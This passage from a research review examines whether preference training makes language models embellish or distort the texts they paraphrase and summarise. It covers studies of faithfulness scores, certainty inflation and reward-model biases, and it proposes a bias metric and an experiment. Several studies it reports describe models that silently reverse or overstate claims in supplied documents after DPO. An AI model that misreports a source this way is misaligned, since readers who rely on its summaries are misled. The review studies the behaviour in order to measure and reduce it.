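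Broader comparisons of style suggest that tuning changes factual prose less than fiction. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compared their continuations with the real ones on six dimensions of style, including how narrative or informational a text is. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 stayed closest to human writing, with an average difference about as large as that between two halves of the same human text.

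Most models became more informational and explicit, while the narrative dimension barely changed. Tuned models can still write more dramatically than people. Continuing a memoir passage about using the word "hope" too casually, GPT-4.5 describes "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope". But when the researchers compared GPT-3.5's chat and completion versions, the two differed most in fiction and relatively little in journalism and academic writing. The completion version had also been through RLHF, so this comparison doesn't isolate the preference step.

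The chat models were also told that their continuations didn't need to be factually correct. A continuation tests whether a model can keep up a style, but gives it no set content to preserve.

Different developers' tuning may push the same habit in different directions. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in models' essays. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words, and its Instruct version used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.6, compared with an average of 3.2 in a sample of human essays.

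Freeburg concludes that Meta's training removed a tendency to use dashes that OpenAI's training amplified. The evidence for Meta is direct but very limited, since the base model's rate comes from four dashes in about 8,000 words. The evidence for OpenAI is indirect, because the company hasn't released GPT-4.1's base model. Some of the human essays also used more dashes than GPT-4.1 did. Still, the large differences between finished models make it risky to assume that one developer's preference training has the same effect as another's.

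### The closest test on a supplied text

The most direct evidence on faithfulness comes from Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026). *Emergent Unfaithfulness* compared how successive versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models summarised a supplied document. The developers of these two open model families publish a version from each stage of training, so each comparison covers the change from example tuning to DPO within one model.

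The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. The two documents in a pair were identical except for their main claim, which each presented as the conclusion of a large study. One claim was one that models tend to accept, and the other contradicted it. Some of the contradictory claims were false statements about health or prejudiced statements about social groups, while others were factual or mathematical errors. A faithful summary would report either claim as written, though it could add a separate note of disagreement.

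| Model | Faithful to agreeable claims, before → after DPO | Faithful to contradictory claims, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 95.9% → 96.2% | 89.6% → 70.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 97.1% → 96.7% | 92.9% → 65.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 99.3% → 98.1% | 94.3% → 86.8% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.9% → 96.6% | 86.6% → 71.9% |

DPO made all four models much less faithful to claims they disagreed with. Often the summary reversed the claim without warning. On health, science and social topics, Tülu 3 70B did this in 6.2 per cent of summaries before DPO and 46.9 per cent afterwards. Later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changed the overall results only slightly.

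This is strong evidence that a preference step can change how a model reports a source. It isn't evidence of embellishment, because correcting a false claim doesn't make it more vivid or far-reaching. The models' opinions may also matter less with ordinary material, since those opinions explained almost none of the changes in certainty that Belem and colleagues found when models rewrote real research findings.

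The high scores on agreeable claims also don't rule out embellishment. The scoring had categories for adding a hedge, a correction or a critical label, but none for making a claim stronger or more dramatic, so a summary that called a result "remarkable" could easily have passed. The documents also presented their claims as firmly established, so summaries had little room to add certainty.

The counts of added hedges are only weak evidence about direction, because the rate fell after DPO in one model family and rose in the other. On agreeable claims, Tülu 3 70B weakened 2.4 per cent of its summaries with added hedges before DPO and 0.6 per cent afterwards, or about 23 and 6 summaries out of 940. A fall in understatement would move the balance towards overstatement even if overstatement stayed the same. In OLMo 3 32B, however, the rate rose from 0.9 to 1.6 per cent.

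Zahraei and colleagues also trained their own model from Llama-3.1-8B on Tülu 3's training data and measured the gap between its faithfulness to agreeable claims and to contradictory ones. The gap was 9.7 percentage points after example tuning and 21.8 after DPO, so example tuning accounted for nearly half of the final gap. Comparing only the base and finished models would not have separated the effects of the two stages. Removing the safety examples from both stages reduced the final gap only slightly, to 20.2 points, though it improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points.

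As with the phrase "rather than", Tülu 3's reward signal didn't clearly predict this behaviour. The reward model scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6 per cent of pairs on safety topics and 97.4 per cent on subjective ones, although another way of pairing the summaries gave conflicting results. The researchers suggest that the preference data mark faithful reports of harmful claims as rejected, but this fits poorly with a reward model that usually scores faithful summaries higher.

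The researchers calculated the probability that each version of OLMo 3 7B assigned to a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries. This let them include the base model, because it didn't have to follow instructions. On safety topics, the preference for faithful summaries fell sharply at DPO and only partly recovered. On subjective topics and on facts and mathematics, it ended stronger than in the base model. The effect of post-training on faithfulness therefore depended on the subject, even within one model.

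### The untested link

Preference training can cause embellishment in a paraphrase only if the reward favours an embellishing trait, training makes the model show more of that trait, and the model still shows it when rewriting text whose meaning it should preserve. The studies support different conditions.

| Link | Evidence for it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raters or reward models favour the trait | Zhou and colleagues on avoiding hedges; Lin and colleagues on longer answers; Juzek and Ward on favoured words | The preferences are often slight, and few of the texts restate a source |
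| Preference training increases the trait in answers or advice | Zhou and colleagues on confident phrasing; *Machine Bullshit* on false product claims and empty rhetoric | The prompts asked for certainty, or the reward was immediate satisfaction |
| Preference training changes how a model reports a supplied text | Zahraei and colleagues on contradictory claims; *TrueBrief* on improved faithfulness | Neither study measured embellishment |
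| Preference training makes a paraphrase more vivid, certain or far-reaching | None | No study has compared these traits before and after the preference step |

Krasitskii and colleagues' experiments with PPO and DPO come closest to testing the effect of preference training on tone, but they found flatter emotion, used strongly emotional sources and have serious inconsistencies. The evidence that preference training is the cause is most complete for inflated certainty. Raters and reward models give hedged text lower scores, confident phrasing increased after RLHF, and most current models tested raise the certainty of what they rewrite, though these findings come from different models and tasks. The claim that ordinary preference training causes added drama is still mostly an inference.

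## How to measure embellishment separately from error

Testing whether preference training makes paraphrases more dramatic requires a measure of drama. The common automatic scores measure faithfulness instead, so a model can do well on them even if nearly every change it makes adds drama.

### How faithfulness scores work

Many scores rely on entailment, meaning that one text implies another. A small language model reads the source and one sentence of the rewrite, then estimates the probability that the source implies the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials this way. Each summary's score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. *PrefixNLI* (2025) also reports the share of sentences that pass, but uses a larger checker, MiniCheck, and keeps only its yes-or-no answers.

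Other scores come from software that generates questions from the rewrite, answers them from both texts and compares the answers. Suppose a paraphrase of the invented Leeds study drops "may" and states that an afternoon walk "brings" a modest improvement in sleep. The question "What does a short afternoon walk improve?" has the same answer in both texts, so the score won't reflect the dropped word unless another question happens to cover it.

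Claim-by-claim checkers first split the rewrite into short statements. In HallDetect, a system described by Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, a language model copies these statements out word for word, because rewording them might silently correct an error. The software then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes 31 overlapping pieces in all, and compares each claim $c$ with every piece $k$:

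$$\text{Score}(c)=\max_k P(\text{entailed}\mid k,c)-\max_k P(\text{contradicted}\mid k,c)$$

A claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts scores close to zero. The overall hallucination score is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores, and just one claim that scores zero or less raises the overall score to its maximum of 1.

In a made-up example, a rewrite with two claims that each score 0.85 has a hallucination score of 0.15. If dropping a hedge lowered one claim's score to 0.55, the hallucination score would rise to 0.32, and the rewrite would still pass at the usual cut-off of 0.5. If the rewrite instead kept the hedge but added a third claim, about the office workers' sleepless years, that scored 0.05, the hallucination score would be 0.67 and the rewrite would fail.

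Large models can also judge a whole response at once. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test that works this way and covers document rewriting, among other tasks. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each fail a response if it contains any claim the source doesn't support. The researchers checked the judges against human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 unfaithful responses and wrongly failed 69 of the 252 faithful ones, while Gemini caught 33 and wrongly failed 42.

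Vectara, a company that has ranked models by their hallucination rates since 2023, first used a model built to detect hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes its move to a judge that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations.

### What the scores leave out

*CHI* (2026) criticises single faithfulness scores for hiding the type of error, since three wrong names can lower a summary's score as much as three wrong numbers. A changed time of day can likewise lower the score as much as a dropped hedge, and a charged phrase may not lower it at all. The FACTS judges, for example, fail a response only for unsupported claims that carry information, and a judge could reasonably decide that "chilling" carries none.

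Entailment is also one-way. "A walk improves sleep" implies "a walk may improve sleep", but not the reverse. A strict entailment check would therefore fail a rewrite that removed a hedge and pass one that added one. A model that strengthens 15 claims and weakens 15 would get the same score as one that strengthens 15 and weakens none, although only the second is biased toward stronger claims.

Running the check in both directions would help. If the rewrite implies the source but the source doesn't imply the rewrite, the rewrite makes the stronger claim. This would work fairly well for changes in hedges and scope, but not in tone. For example, one of El and Zou's models changed "a deadly explosion" to "a devastating blast", and neither phrase implies the other.

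A text can also pass a fact check while toning down its source. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) had three models turn about 2,000 news articles into stories told by an assigned narrator. In a claim-by-claim audit of 1,445 of the stories, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article. In 34 per cent of those 562, at least one judge found that the story distorted who was responsible for what, in a way the choice of narrator didn't justify. One article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner. In the story, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which leaves out who committed it.

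Two judges agreed on such a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories (5 per cent), so the 34 per cent figure depends heavily on how strict each judge was. Of the distortions that concerned a perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67 per cent reduced the perpetrator's responsibility. A model can therefore understate the most serious fact in an article even when asked for a story, which invites drama.

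Faithfulness scores can also change when the meaning doesn't. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on summaries that GPT-4o had reworded with edits meant to preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. All six scores changed to some degree. MiniCheck was among the most stable, but it was less reliable on sentences rewritten as logically equivalent negatives. A small drop in a faithfulness score after preference training might therefore reflect only a change in the model's wording.

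Some newer measures cover exaggeration but, like Singha Roy and colleagues' scale, leave out understatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores scientific claims from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives its judge six questions about certainty. Four are about whether the summary overstates, for example by omitting "may" or "suggests", and none is specifically about whether it has added a hedge.

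### Two numbers instead of one

To measure bias, a researcher can match each claim in the rewrite with its counterpart in the source and record whether it became stronger, became weaker, changed in some other way or stayed the same. Among $n$ claims, let $u$ be the number that moved up, $d$ the number that moved down and $s$ the number that changed without becoming stronger or weaker, as when an afternoon walk becomes a morning one. Then

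$$\text{error rate}=\frac{u+d+s}{n},\qquad \text{embellishment bias}=\frac{u-d}{n}.$$

Each form of embellishment needs its own count. An invented detail has nothing in the source to compare it with, so it counts as an upward change if it adds drama and as an error without direction if it is routine. Vivid details omitted from the rewrite must count as downward changes, or the measure would be biased towards finding embellishment.

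Suppose two models each rewrite 100 claims:

| | Moved up | Moved down | Error rate | Embellishment bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 15 | 30% | 0 |
| Model B | 11 | 1 | 12% | +10 points |

Model B looks much more faithful, and for many purposes it would be the better choice. But its changes nearly all go one way. If upward and downward changes were equally likely, the chance of at least 11 out of 12 going up would be

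$$\frac{\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}}=\frac{13}{4096}\approx 0.003.$$

Doubling this probability to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided sign test p-value of $p\approx0.006$. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for model B's bias. Model A shows no sign of bias.

The test assumes that the changes are independent. If all 11 upward changes came from one press release rewritten in an excited tone, they would be closer to a single observation. A study should therefore sample many documents and calculate uncertainty by document rather than by claim.

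The difference in quality also matters to readers, because someone who reads a single paraphrase is more likely to meet an overstatement from model A (15 claims in 100) than from model B (11 in 100). Model B's bias does harm mainly at volume, because its errors accumulate across thousands of articles, while model A's roughly cancel.

### When flattening and inflation happen together

An audit of AI summaries in web browsers shows why tone and accuracy need separate scores. The audit, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. On average, the articles supported 82.8 per cent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The remaining 14.7 per cent could not be verified from the article. Edge had the most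 accurate summaries (88.3 per cent) but also changed the tone most in several respects. It reduced the anger in 73 per cent of angry articles, compared with 53 per cent for Chrome and 42 per cent for Comet.

Xia and colleagues also report emotional changes separately for articles that did and didn't express the emotion:

| Emotion | Articles expressing it that lost some | Articles without it that gained some |
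|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The summaries removed anger far more often than they added it, but they both removed and added fear fairly often. In Comet, the two rates for fear were close, at 17 and 14 per cent. Which effect is more common overall depends on how many of the articles express fear. At the average rates, the summaries would add fear to more articles than they removed it from if fewer than about 36 per cent of the articles expressed it.

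A simple line can describe how both effects arise. As an illustration rather than a measurement, suppose we score drama from 0 to 10 and find that

$$\text{output drama}=a+b\times\text{source drama}.$$

The number $b$ is how much of the difference between a plain source and a dramatic one survives rewriting, and $a$ is the drama the model would give to a source with none. Suppose preference training changes $a$ from 0.5 to 2 and $b$ from 0.9 to 0.5:

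| Source drama | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

Training has brought the outputs closer together, from 7.2 points apart to 4, and has made the plain text more dramatic. In this example, training makes the output more dramatic for every source below 3.75 and less dramatic for every source above it.

Krasitskii and colleagues used the variance of sentiment as their main measure, and filtered out sources without clear sentiment. Under the line above, the outputs would have $b^2$ times the variance of the sources, a fall of 69 per cent. A researcher who saw only that figure, or tested only dramatic sources, would conclude that training had made the model plainer, while one who tested only research abstracts would conclude that it had taught the model to embellish.

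Measurement error can produce the same pattern. If the scorer overrates a source by chance, the rewrite will tend to score lower even if the model has changed nothing, and if it underrates a source, the rewrite will tend to score higher. This makes the fitted line too flat. The same problem affects the browser audit, because some of the "fearless" articles that gained fear may have contained fear that the scorer missed. Scoring each source several times would reduce the error.

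### Repeated rewriting and attractors

If a model keeps rewriting its own output, the line also predicts where the text will end up. Drama stops changing when the output equals the input:

$$x^*=a+bx^*\quad\Rightarrow\quad x^*=\frac{a}{1-b}.$$

With the illustrative figures, this fixed point is 5 before training and 4 afterwards. Texts below it become more dramatic and texts above it less so, with each round multiplying the distance to the fixed point by $b$. After five rounds, a source that started at 1 would reach about 2.6 with the earlier model and 3.9 with the trained one. The trained model has a less dramatic fixed point, but plain texts approach it much faster.

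In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found fixed points of this kind for other traits. Their experiments were modelled on the children's game of telephone. They gave a model a text written by a person and an instruction, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and ran five chains for each combination. At each round they measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

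For each trait, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one, with intercept $I$ and slope $s$. They call $I/(1-s)$ the position of an attractor, a value towards which texts drift, and $1-s$ its strength. The position corresponds to $a/(1-b)$, but the strength isn't directly comparable to $1-b$ because it describes a whole chain rather than one rewrite. If a single rewrite had a slope of 0.9, the slope over 50 rounds would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so a weak pull in each rewrite would give a strength close to 1 for the chain.

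The fitted lines implied an attractor for every model, task and trait. The pull was weakest for rephrasing, stronger for taking inspiration and strongest for continuing the text. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other traits and fell quickly to nearly zero. When the models only rephrased, the spread of positivity stayed close to that of the original texts. This is some evidence that paraphrasing does not strongly flatten ordinary sentiment.

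Two of the models, both versions of Llama 3, produced chains that clustered around two levels of positivity rather than one. A single line can't describe both levels, so a study of drama should plot the outputs before relying on a fixed point.

Perez and colleagues also compared the base and Instruct versions of two models. The Instruct versions had attractors at shorter lengths and greater reading difficulty, but the attractors for positivity and toxicity were nearly the same in both versions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, and the four traits don't include drama or certainty, so the experiment is more useful as a method for studying embellishment than as evidence about it.

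### What a fair comparison has to control

Dramatic sources usually differ from plain ones in subject as well as tone. A model might add drama to text about wars and remove it from text about tax policy, whatever the original wording. To separate the effects of subject and tone, an editor can write a plain and a dramatic version of each source, with identical facts and hedges. Any difference between the model's rewrites of the two versions must then come from tone or from chance. Zhou and Zhang used a similar design to test how models judge headlines, varying the framing of the same event.

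Controlling length in only one direction can also create a new bias. RewardBench, a test of reward models, requires preferred answers to be no longer than the rejected ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the published data and found that always choosing the shorter answer would be right 59.7 per cent of the time. Researchers who match rewrites for length should therefore check that length alone can't predict which rewrite is more dramatic.

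They also need to compare models that reword to a similar degree, since a model that copies its source can't embellish it. Dreyer and colleagues varied how freely a summariser trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles could copy. When its summaries were about 10 per cent new by their measure of rewording, human annotators found 95 per cent of sampled sentences faithful. At 71 per cent new, the figure fell to 77 per cent. The researchers proposed comparing systems at the point where each is 50 per cent new. Otherwise, a preference-trained model could seem less faithful than its reference model only because it paraphrases more.

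Human rewrites provide a baseline for how much change to expect from the task itself. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used students' own revisions as a control for models' edits of the same essays. On a computed map of the essays' meaning, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in varied directions, while the models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction. But the students were revising their own arguments and could change their minds, so a better control for factual rewriting would be professional editors working on other people's texts with the same instruction as the model.

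The judge can introduce its own bias. Swapping the order of the two texts, as Belem and colleagues did with their certainty judge, removes any preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for confident prose. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that making one of two candidate texts sound more assertive shifted judges' verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, and by 2 points or less with a different judging procedure. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the wrong answers are assertive and the correct ones hedged.

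People may share the preference. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human raters tended to prefer model-improved scientific texts to the originals, especially for clarity and excitement. They may still recognise exaggeration, but their preference is a reason to ask which text claims more rather than which is better. Using a model judge from a different family from the model under test, as Park and colleagues did, is a further precaution, because models tend to favour their own output.

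### Do judges notice a stronger claim?

A judge can be consistent without measuring what it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues tested this by making small edits to scientific claims. Some edits made a claim go beyond its evidence while keeping the same facts and register and nearly the same length. Others changed only the format, register or word order, which should not have affected the judge's verdict.

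One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then judged whether one sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which had been edited. The researchers kept 246 strengthening edits and 96 neutral ones whose intended effect most annotators confirmed.

Seven models from other families graded the sentences. The researchers converted each model's grades to verdicts, using a cut-off that left the verdict unchanged after at least 90 per cent of neutral edits. On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of neutral edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of edits that made a claim stronger or broader.

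| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the finding | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general property | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Neutral edits | 2.9–8.4% |

Intensified wording and certainty inflation are therefore the hardest kinds of embellishment for these judges to detect. The judges also differed, with Claude Haiku 4.5 changing its verdict after 56 per cent of the strengthening edits and Llama 4 Scout after 9 per cent.

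Chen and colleagues group the edits by whether they change what a claim covers (scope) or how firm it is (strength). On average, judges noticed 38.3 per cent of the scope edits and 26.2 per cent of the strength edits. All seven judges did better on scope, though the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. Detection rates for the two groups overlap, since judges noticed when an edit removed conditions, which counts as a strength edit, more often than when it widened a population, which counts as a scope edit. Chen and colleagues state in the abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they report in the results section that they haven't run that test.

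Such low detection rates could hide a large bias. Suppose a model removed the hedge from 20 per cent of its rewrites, and a judge's verdict changed after 21 per cent of hedge removals and 5.5 per cent of neutral edits. The verdict would then change for about 8.6 per cent of the rewrites, compared with 5.5 per cent if the model had removed no hedges. Side-by-side comparison may be more sensitive. Belem and colleagues chose it because older classifiers, which scored each text separately, rated nearly all the texts as highly certain.

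A researcher can correct for changes the judge misses by planting edits of known direction among the rewrites and measuring how many the judge finds. The planted edits must include both strengthened and weakened claims, whereas Chen and colleagues' test included only strengthened ones. If a judge caught 40 per cent of strengthened claims and 20 per cent of weakened ones, the unbiased model A, which strengthened 15 claims and weakened 15, would appear to have strengthened six and weakened three.

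### The deciding experiment

With these measures, one experiment could test the four views against each other. Researchers would start with a single base model and fine-tune it on example answers to create one checkpoint, or saved version. They would then make several copies of that checkpoint and give each the same prompts and the same amount of preference training, varying only the feedback:

- **Ordinary:** raters see the source and choose the better rewrite.
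- **Vividness-balanced:** the same kind of comparisons, selected so that the more vivid rewrite wins exactly half the time at any given difference in length.
- **Engagement:** readers choose which text they would click on or share.
- **Faithfulness-only:** raters choose the rewrite that keeps closer to the source, and penalise overstatement and understatement equally.

Every version would need more than one training run at each of several values of $\beta$, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. If rewards favour embellishment, the covariance result implies that loosening the penalty should increase embellishment. Readers in the engagement condition should see the source in half of their comparisons, to avoid the ambiguity in El and Zou's results.

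All the trained models, the checkpoint and human editors would then paraphrase, summarise and simplify the same matched sources. For the base model, researchers could instead compare the probabilities it assigns to faithful, heightened and toned-down versions, much as Zahraei and colleagues did.

The views predict different changes in embellishment bias from the example-tuned checkpoint:

| View | Ordinary feedback | Vividness-balanced feedback | Engagement feedback |
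|---|---|---|---|
| Approval causes embellishment | Rises, and more at low β | Rises much less | May also rise |
| Engagement causes it | Little change | Little change | Rises, and more at low β |
| Preference training makes prose plainer | Falls, mainly on dramatic sources | Falls less | No clear prediction |
| Models inherit it from human writing | Little change, with the bias already present in the base model | Little change | Little change |

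Under every view, feedback on faithfulness alone should reduce any bias toward embellishment. If there is a bias and it doesn't shrink, the raters probably missed the embellishments, or the training failed.

If embellishment rose equally with ordinary and vividness-balanced feedback, raters' taste for vivid prose couldn't be the cause, and researchers would have to look at other traits, such as confidence. The bias might also rise on plain sources and fall on dramatic ones, as in the linear illustration. The approval view and the plainer-prose view would then each hold for some texts, and an average over all the sources could show no effect.

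The experiment would need a fairly large sample. Suppose the checkpoint strengthens 12.5 per cent of claims and weakens 7.5 per cent, and training changes these figures to 15 and 5 per cent. The bias then rises from 5 points to 10, while the error rate stays at 20 per cent. Even with a perfect judge, researchers would need about 1,200 claims per model, each from a different document, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. They would need several times as many with a judge that missed two thirds of the changes.

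## What changes when prompts or training signals are altered

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but researchers have tried to correct several of the traits involved, and a successful fix can be evidence about the cause. If correcting the preference data removes a bias, the data probably helped produce it. The evidence is weaker when a fix only counteracts the bias. For example, telling a model to hedge every sentence would offset certainty inflation whatever its cause.

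### Telling the model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues tested whether models alter research findings less when told not to. They added three instructions, one after another, to their requests for paraphrases and news versions of the findings: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't shift the certainty of the original. Averaged over five models, the share of rewrites that changed the source's certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news versions.

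The two general instructions produced most of that fall, but the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the instruction about certainty balanced increases and decreases, partly by creating new errors. Subtracting the increases from the totals shows that the models lowered certainty in about 18 per cent of paraphrases and 17 per cent of news versions with only the general instructions, and in about 21 per cent of both when the certainty instruction was added.

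A model can be balanced in this way and still be inaccurate. Suppose it summarises two drug trials, changing "may reduce deaths" to "reduces deaths" in the first summary and making the reverse change in the second. Its average certainty is right, but doctors who rely on these summaries will trust the first drug too much and the second too little.

Changes remain in around 40 per cent of rewrites, but some of these are probably mistakes by the automatic judge. If those mistakes are equally common in both directions, they make the results look more balanced as real changes become rarer. They wouldn't explain why lowered certainty became more common, though.

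This remedy was tested on rewriting, but it reveals little about where the bias came from, because a prompt leaves the model's training unchanged. It suggests that the lean towards certainty is partly a default that models can drop when prompted, not just a failure to detect hedges. But the prompt has to name the trait, since Peters and Chin-Yee's general warning against inaccuracies made the claims in summaries broader. Belem and colleagues suggest showing the model sample rewrites, or using a checker to reject rewrites that change the source's level of certainty, but they haven't tested either.

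### Correcting the preference data

The best evidence that preference data can cause unfaithfulness comes from a study of question answering. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that raters may choose a false answer because it reads better. In its example, a rater comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia might prefer "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to a plain "Canberra".

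They took a large public collection of preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or hallucinated. They also added artificial falsehoods and balanced the mix, which left 45,000 pairs. Where a hallucinated response had been preferred to a factual one, they swapped the two so that training would favour the factual response.

Their method, F-DPO, also changes the training loss. Let $m$ be the usual DPO margin, which measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The new loss is

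$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100. Ordinary DPO pushes less hard as the margin grows, because the pair already counts as learned. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the margin has reached 50, F-DPO still pushes about 150 times as hard on a factual-against-hallucinated pair as ordinary DPO would.

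The researchers tested the swap and the new loss separately on five models. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for factual reliability, and these are the percentages that scored below 5 out of 10:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | Full F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
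| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

Ordinary DPO made four of these models less factual. Swapping the misordered pairs returned the error rate in all four to roughly its starting level or below. Because the swap changes only which response is labelled as preferred, this is fairly direct evidence that those pairs caused the decline. The larger gains from full F-DPO are less informative about the cause, since a strong enough push towards factual answers could also correct errors unrelated to preference data.

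Some of the differences are only a point or two and could be due to chance. The balancing may also have made misordered pairs more common than they are in ordinary preference data. The models had all been through instruction tuning before the experiment began, so "before DPO" doesn't mean before any preference training. F-DPO isn't completely reliable. In a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 9.8 per cent at the start, 14.2 per cent after ordinary DPO and 11.6 per cent after F-DPO.

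Chaduvula and colleagues didn't test rewriting. Their judge compared answers with general knowledge, not with a source, and they acknowledge that a factual-or-not label misses omitted caveats. A paraphrase that dropped the "may" from the Leeds study could easily count as factual. To adapt the method, a developer would label whether each rewrite's claims are stronger than, weaker than or as strong as the source's, then reverse the preference wherever a distorted rewrite was preferred to a faithful one. Reversing only the preferences for overstated rewrites would leave those for understated ones in the data, and might teach the model to understate.

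### Retraining the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models that had favoured jargon, vagueness and other traits more than people did. They looked for training pairs in which neither response showed a given trait, then had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to exaggerate it, so that the reward models would learn to prefer responses without the trait. They then trained the reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too artificial.

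The retrained models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 per cent of test pairs, down from 39.4 per cent. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement between the reward models and people fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured those two traits no more than people did, so training against them went too far.

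Penalising vividness risks the same overshoot. If a reward model already favours vivid rewrites no more than readers do, adding pairs in which the vivid version always loses would train it to favour flat prose, even when the source is vivid. Half of the new pairs should instead have a losing version that omits a striking detail from the source.

The result shows that new preference pairs can change which responses a reward model scores highly, but it is weaker evidence about where the original bias came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues left the skewed pairs in the data and added others that pointed the opposite way, which could have reduced the bias even if the skewed pairs hadn't caused it. Rebalancing the original pairs would be a better test. The study also used chat questions, not rewriting tasks, and didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it doesn't show whether such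 a model would write differently.

### Rewarding support from the source

An older experiment did change the reward for a rewriting task. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues began with a model trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by imitating the articles' opening sentences. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using as the reward the log-probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the article implied the summary. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point.

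One model had a strong penalty and the other a weak one, equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.25 and 0.11 in the formula used earlier. The models also used different sampling temperatures, so differences in their results may not be due to the penalty alone. Human raters judged 100 summaries from each model.

| Measure | Imitation only | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the article (classifier) | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
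| Supported by the article (raters) | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures what matters (raters) | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise (raters) | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The new reward doubled the share of summaries that raters found fully supported. The classifier was much more lenient than the raters, and the model could learn to avoid only the errors that the classifier detected. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title that wasn't in the article.

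The starting model had probably learned to add such details from its examples. An opening sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and raters found only 23.6 per cent of the human-written summaries fully supported. This fits the view that models inherit unfaithfulness from human writing, although adding a job title doesn't make a summary more dramatic. Roit and colleagues also removed the examples that the classifier marked as unsupported and repeated the imitation training. The classifier's score rose from 63.9 to 74.5 per cent, but the raters' score rose only from 27.3 to 31.3, which could be due to chance. Cleaning the examples may not be enough, or the classifier may have been poor at identifying which ones to remove.

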